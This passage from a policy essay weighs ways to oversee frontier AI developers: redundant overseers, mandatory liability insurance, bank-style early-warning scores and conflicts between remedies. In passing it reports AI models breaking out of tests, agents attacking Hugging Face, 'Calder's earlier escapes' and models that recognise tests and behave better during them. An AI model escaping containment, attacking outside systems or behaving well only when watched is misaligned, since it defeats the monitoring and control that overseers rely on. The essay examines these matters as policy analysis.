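Redundancy works better when the overseers can take over from each other partway through. If either could act on what the other found, and each task failed only when both independently failed at it, each task would succeed 99% of the time and the whole process about 94%. Duplicating only the task of finding out would raise the whole process's chance of success from 53% to about 58%. To take over from each other, the overseers would have to share evidence, which could also spread one body's mistakes to the other.

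If both overseers have to agree before acting, the gain disappears and the chance of success falls to 28%. Giving each the power to act alone avoids this but produces more false alarms. The political scientist Scott Sagan has warned that people become less careful when they know someone else is checking. If each overseer became so much less careful that it succeeded only 31% of the time, the pair would do slightly worse than one careful overseer.

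### Insurance

An insurer could act as a second overseer, funded from a different source. Because it pays for the harm its customers cause, it has reason to charge careless ones more, inspect them or refuse to cover them.

Petrol stations provide some of the best evidence that this can work. Many American states ran funds that paid to clean up leaks from underground fuel tanks, and Michigan replaced its fund with private insurance. Yin, Kunreuther and White (2009), in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, estimated that the change reduced leaks by more than 20%. Cato Institute's *Does Private Insurance Reduce Environmental Accidents?* puts this at more than 3,000 leaks avoided over eight years, at an average clean-up cost of $125,000 each. Private insurers gave owners a financial reason to close or replace tanks that were likely to leak. Insurance can also succeed where fines fail,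 because small firms can escape a fine by going bankrupt, as Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011) point out in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?*

However, the Michigan study compared private insurance with a state fund, so it doesn't show whether insurers do better than inspectors. Insurers could also learn from thousands of similar tanks that leaked fairly often, whereas there are only a few frontier developers, and none has had a catastrophic accident.

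Regulation through insurance would probably need four conditions to work for AI:

1. Developers must be legally responsible for the harm they cause. Comments published in the Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) argue that insurance probably won't reduce risk without liability, since a company has little reason to insure against costs it doesn't have to pay.
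2. Liability should be clear and strict, meaning that the developer pays whether or not it was careless. Trout explains that courts usually judge carelessness by comparing a company with the rest of its industry. A single insurer for all developers could then save money by keeping the industry's standards low.
3. The cover must be large and include catastrophes. Trout expects that if the law required only about $100 million of cover and allowed exclusions, insurers would mostly wait to see what claims came in. He would require the few frontier developers to buy at least $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes.
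4. The insurer must be financially strong and independent of any one developer, or it will have little reason or ability to push back.

Nobody currently sells cover on this scale. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that the reinsurer Munich Re offers up to $50 million against errors by AI models, and quotes the head of one specialist insurer as saying that cover in the billions "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". Anthropic has warned investors that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. Other insurers are withdrawing, and by mid-2026 they had filed 2,369 exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies across 49 American states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*.

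Trout's answer is the jointly owned insurer, backed by a threat that governments will make existing insurers offer cover together if it isn't set up. Developers could probably afford the cover. At a yearly premium of 10% of the sum insured, $2 billion of cover would cost $200 million a year, or 1% of revenue for a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion.

Insurers, however, might not know what to demand. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, draw on more than 20 years of insurance against cyber attacks. Companies kept most attacks secret, so insurers had little data. Insurers assessed customers with questionnaires that missed important technical details, and mostly set premiums by revenue or industry, so a company that improved its security often paid no less. The lawyers insurers sent in after an attack sometimes discouraged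 customers from recording what had gone wrong, in case someone sued.

Trout replies that premiums based on a company's size can still discourage it from expanding too fast, and that insurers can require specific precautions. He adds that cyber insurers stayed profitable in 2017, when claims came to only 32.4% of premiums despite two enormous attacks. But those profits show only that insurers charged enough to cover their losses, not that they made anyone safer. Schwarcz and Wolff's evidence is more relevant, and they sensibly conclude that governments should require incident reporting before they rely on insurers. The reports would help both regulators and insurers.

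Even $2 billion may be small compared with the possible harm. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. The experts gave 18 of these risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, within five years if companies and governments carried on as usual. These are opinions about events with no track record, so the percentages deserve little confidence. But an insurer that could lose at most $2 billion in a $100 billion disaster would have no financial stake in the other 98% of the losses. Its precautions might still prevent the whole disaster, since the same safeguard often stops both small and large accidents, but they would do less against dangers that arise only in the largest ones.

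### Early-warning indicators

Since 1991, American law has required regulators to act when a bank's capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses, falls below set levels. In the worst cases they must normally close the bank. Legislators wanted to stop officials from giving failing banks one more chance.

The results have been disappointing. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2011 that every bank that went through this procedure and then failed since 2008 had still cost the deposit insurance fund money. Capital usually falls only after loans have gone bad, so the warning comes late. Silicon Valley Bank still counted as well capitalised shortly before it collapsed in 2023.

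Mehta proposes a warning system for AI, modelled on the stricter banking rules that followed the 2008 crisis. It would cover AI that developers use internally, where the break-ins of 2026 began. Developers and outside researchers would report dangers to a government office, which would pass the reports to specialists with agreed plans for responding. Three measures would determine how much testing, auditing and isolation an AI system needed, but developers could cheat on each one.

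The first measure estimates how much damage a model could do. It multiplies the computing power used in training by scores from 0 to 1 for autonomy and reach. Suppose Calder's training compute counts as 100 and its model scores 0.9 for autonomy. If Calder claims that its test environment limits the model's reach to 0.01, the estimate is 0.9. If the agents can get onto the internet and their true reach is 0.5, the estimate should be 45. Mehta would set a minimum reach score for powerful models. With a minimum of 0.1, the estimate would be 9, a fifth of the true figure.

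The autonomy score also compares each model with the most autonomous one in the industry. If a competitor doubles the record, Calder's score halves, even though its model is just as dangerous. Mehta sees this as a way to keep the scale up to date, but it could make individual models look safer while the industry becomes more dangerous.

His second measure counts the hours that experts have spent trying to make a model misbehave. An hour with full access to the model counts five times as much as an hour with ordinary user access, and hours worked by independent testers count for more than those worked by the developer's own. A developer could raise its total cheaply by paying people to repeat attacks that no longer work. Mehta suggests discounting repeated tests, though someone would have to decide which tests were new.

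The third measure is how consistently a model behaves safely in standard tests. A developer could train its model on similar tests, or the model might recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual.

Banks cheated in comparable ways, by choosing assumptions that made their loans look safer. Regulators eventually required banks to count their risk-weighted assets as at least 72.5% of the figure from a standard formula, even if their own estimates were lower. Mehta borrows this idea for AI. Developers would publish their own estimate of a model's potential damage beside one from a standard formula, and outside auditors could check both. That would expose a developer that had understated the damage its model could do, but not a model that behaves well only during tests, because an honest auditor who ran the same tests would get the same good score.

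A developer that knows where a fixed threshold lies can also cheat through timing, by releasing a model just below it or hurrying to cross it before stricter rules begin. Mehta would base most requirements on measurements over recent weeks or months, which are harder to manipulate through timing, and would tighten controls immediately if a test revealed a dangerous ability.

Collecting reports from several developers could also reveal dangers that no single company would recognise. Anthropic's models had broken out of tests as early as April, three months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. If Anthropic had noticed and reported the first case at once, a central office could have warned OpenAI.

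Mehta acknowledges that the comparison with banks has limits. Auditors can check a bank's accounts against each other, but they have no similar way to check an AI model's abilities. A central bank can lend money to stop a panic, whereas nobody could undo the spread of a dangerous model. His system is also untested, and precise-looking scores could reassure people without good reason. It would be safer to begin with triggers that are easy to verify, such as an agent reaching an outside system, and to use the combined scores only to decide whom to inspect first.

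### Where the remedies conflict

The people who understand frontier models best have often worked for the companies that make them. Suppose former employees would notice 80% of serious problems but play down a quarter of those, while outsiders would notice 50% and report them all. The former employees would report 60% of the problems, so they would still be more useful. If they played down half, they would report only 40%, and the overseer should prefer the outsiders. Mehta would mix the two, rotating in staff from AI companies who would step aside from cases about their own employer. Officials would also have to wait before taking jobs at the companies, though a long wait would deter some of the best candidates.

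Automatic action conflicts with judgement and can also discourage honest reporting. Calder loses $130 million from a pause that its own report helps to trigger. If it thinks it has a 60% chance of hiding an incident, being found out has to cost it more than $325 million to make honesty worthwhile. Aviation relies on confidential reports because pilots admit more when they don't expect punishment. An AI overseer could likewise accept reports of near misses without ordering a pause, but developers would want to call everything a near miss. The definition would have to depend on something outsiders can check, such as whether an agent reached another organisation's system.

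Auditors need access to a developer's secrets, and each extra person with access makes a leak more likely. If each has a 0.5% chance of leaking something important in a year, ten people together have about a 5% chance and 100 people about 39%. A stolen model could be used for years, so this danger is real even if developers exaggerate it. Auditors could work only on the developer's premises, with each team seeing only the parts it needs. But Calder's earlier escapes show why someone also has to see all the parts together. Giving a few people full access is probably safer than giving many people partial access, provided the developer doesn't choose those few.

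A fast decision leaves little time to consult the people it affects. When the American government cut off foreign users of Anthropic's models in June, it acted within hours but on doubtful legal authority. Governments can reduce this conflict between speed and consultation by agreeing in advance on what will trigger a pause, how long it can last and who can overturn it. This gives them time to debate the rules before they have to apply them quickly.

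Consent given in advance also goes out of date, but regular renewals give opponents a chance to end the overseer, as Russia did when it vetoed the renewal of the UN's North Korea panel. The overseer could keep its milder powers, such as the right to receive incident reports, until a majority repeals them. Its power to halt training could lapse after five years unless a majority renews it, and no single member could veto the renewal.
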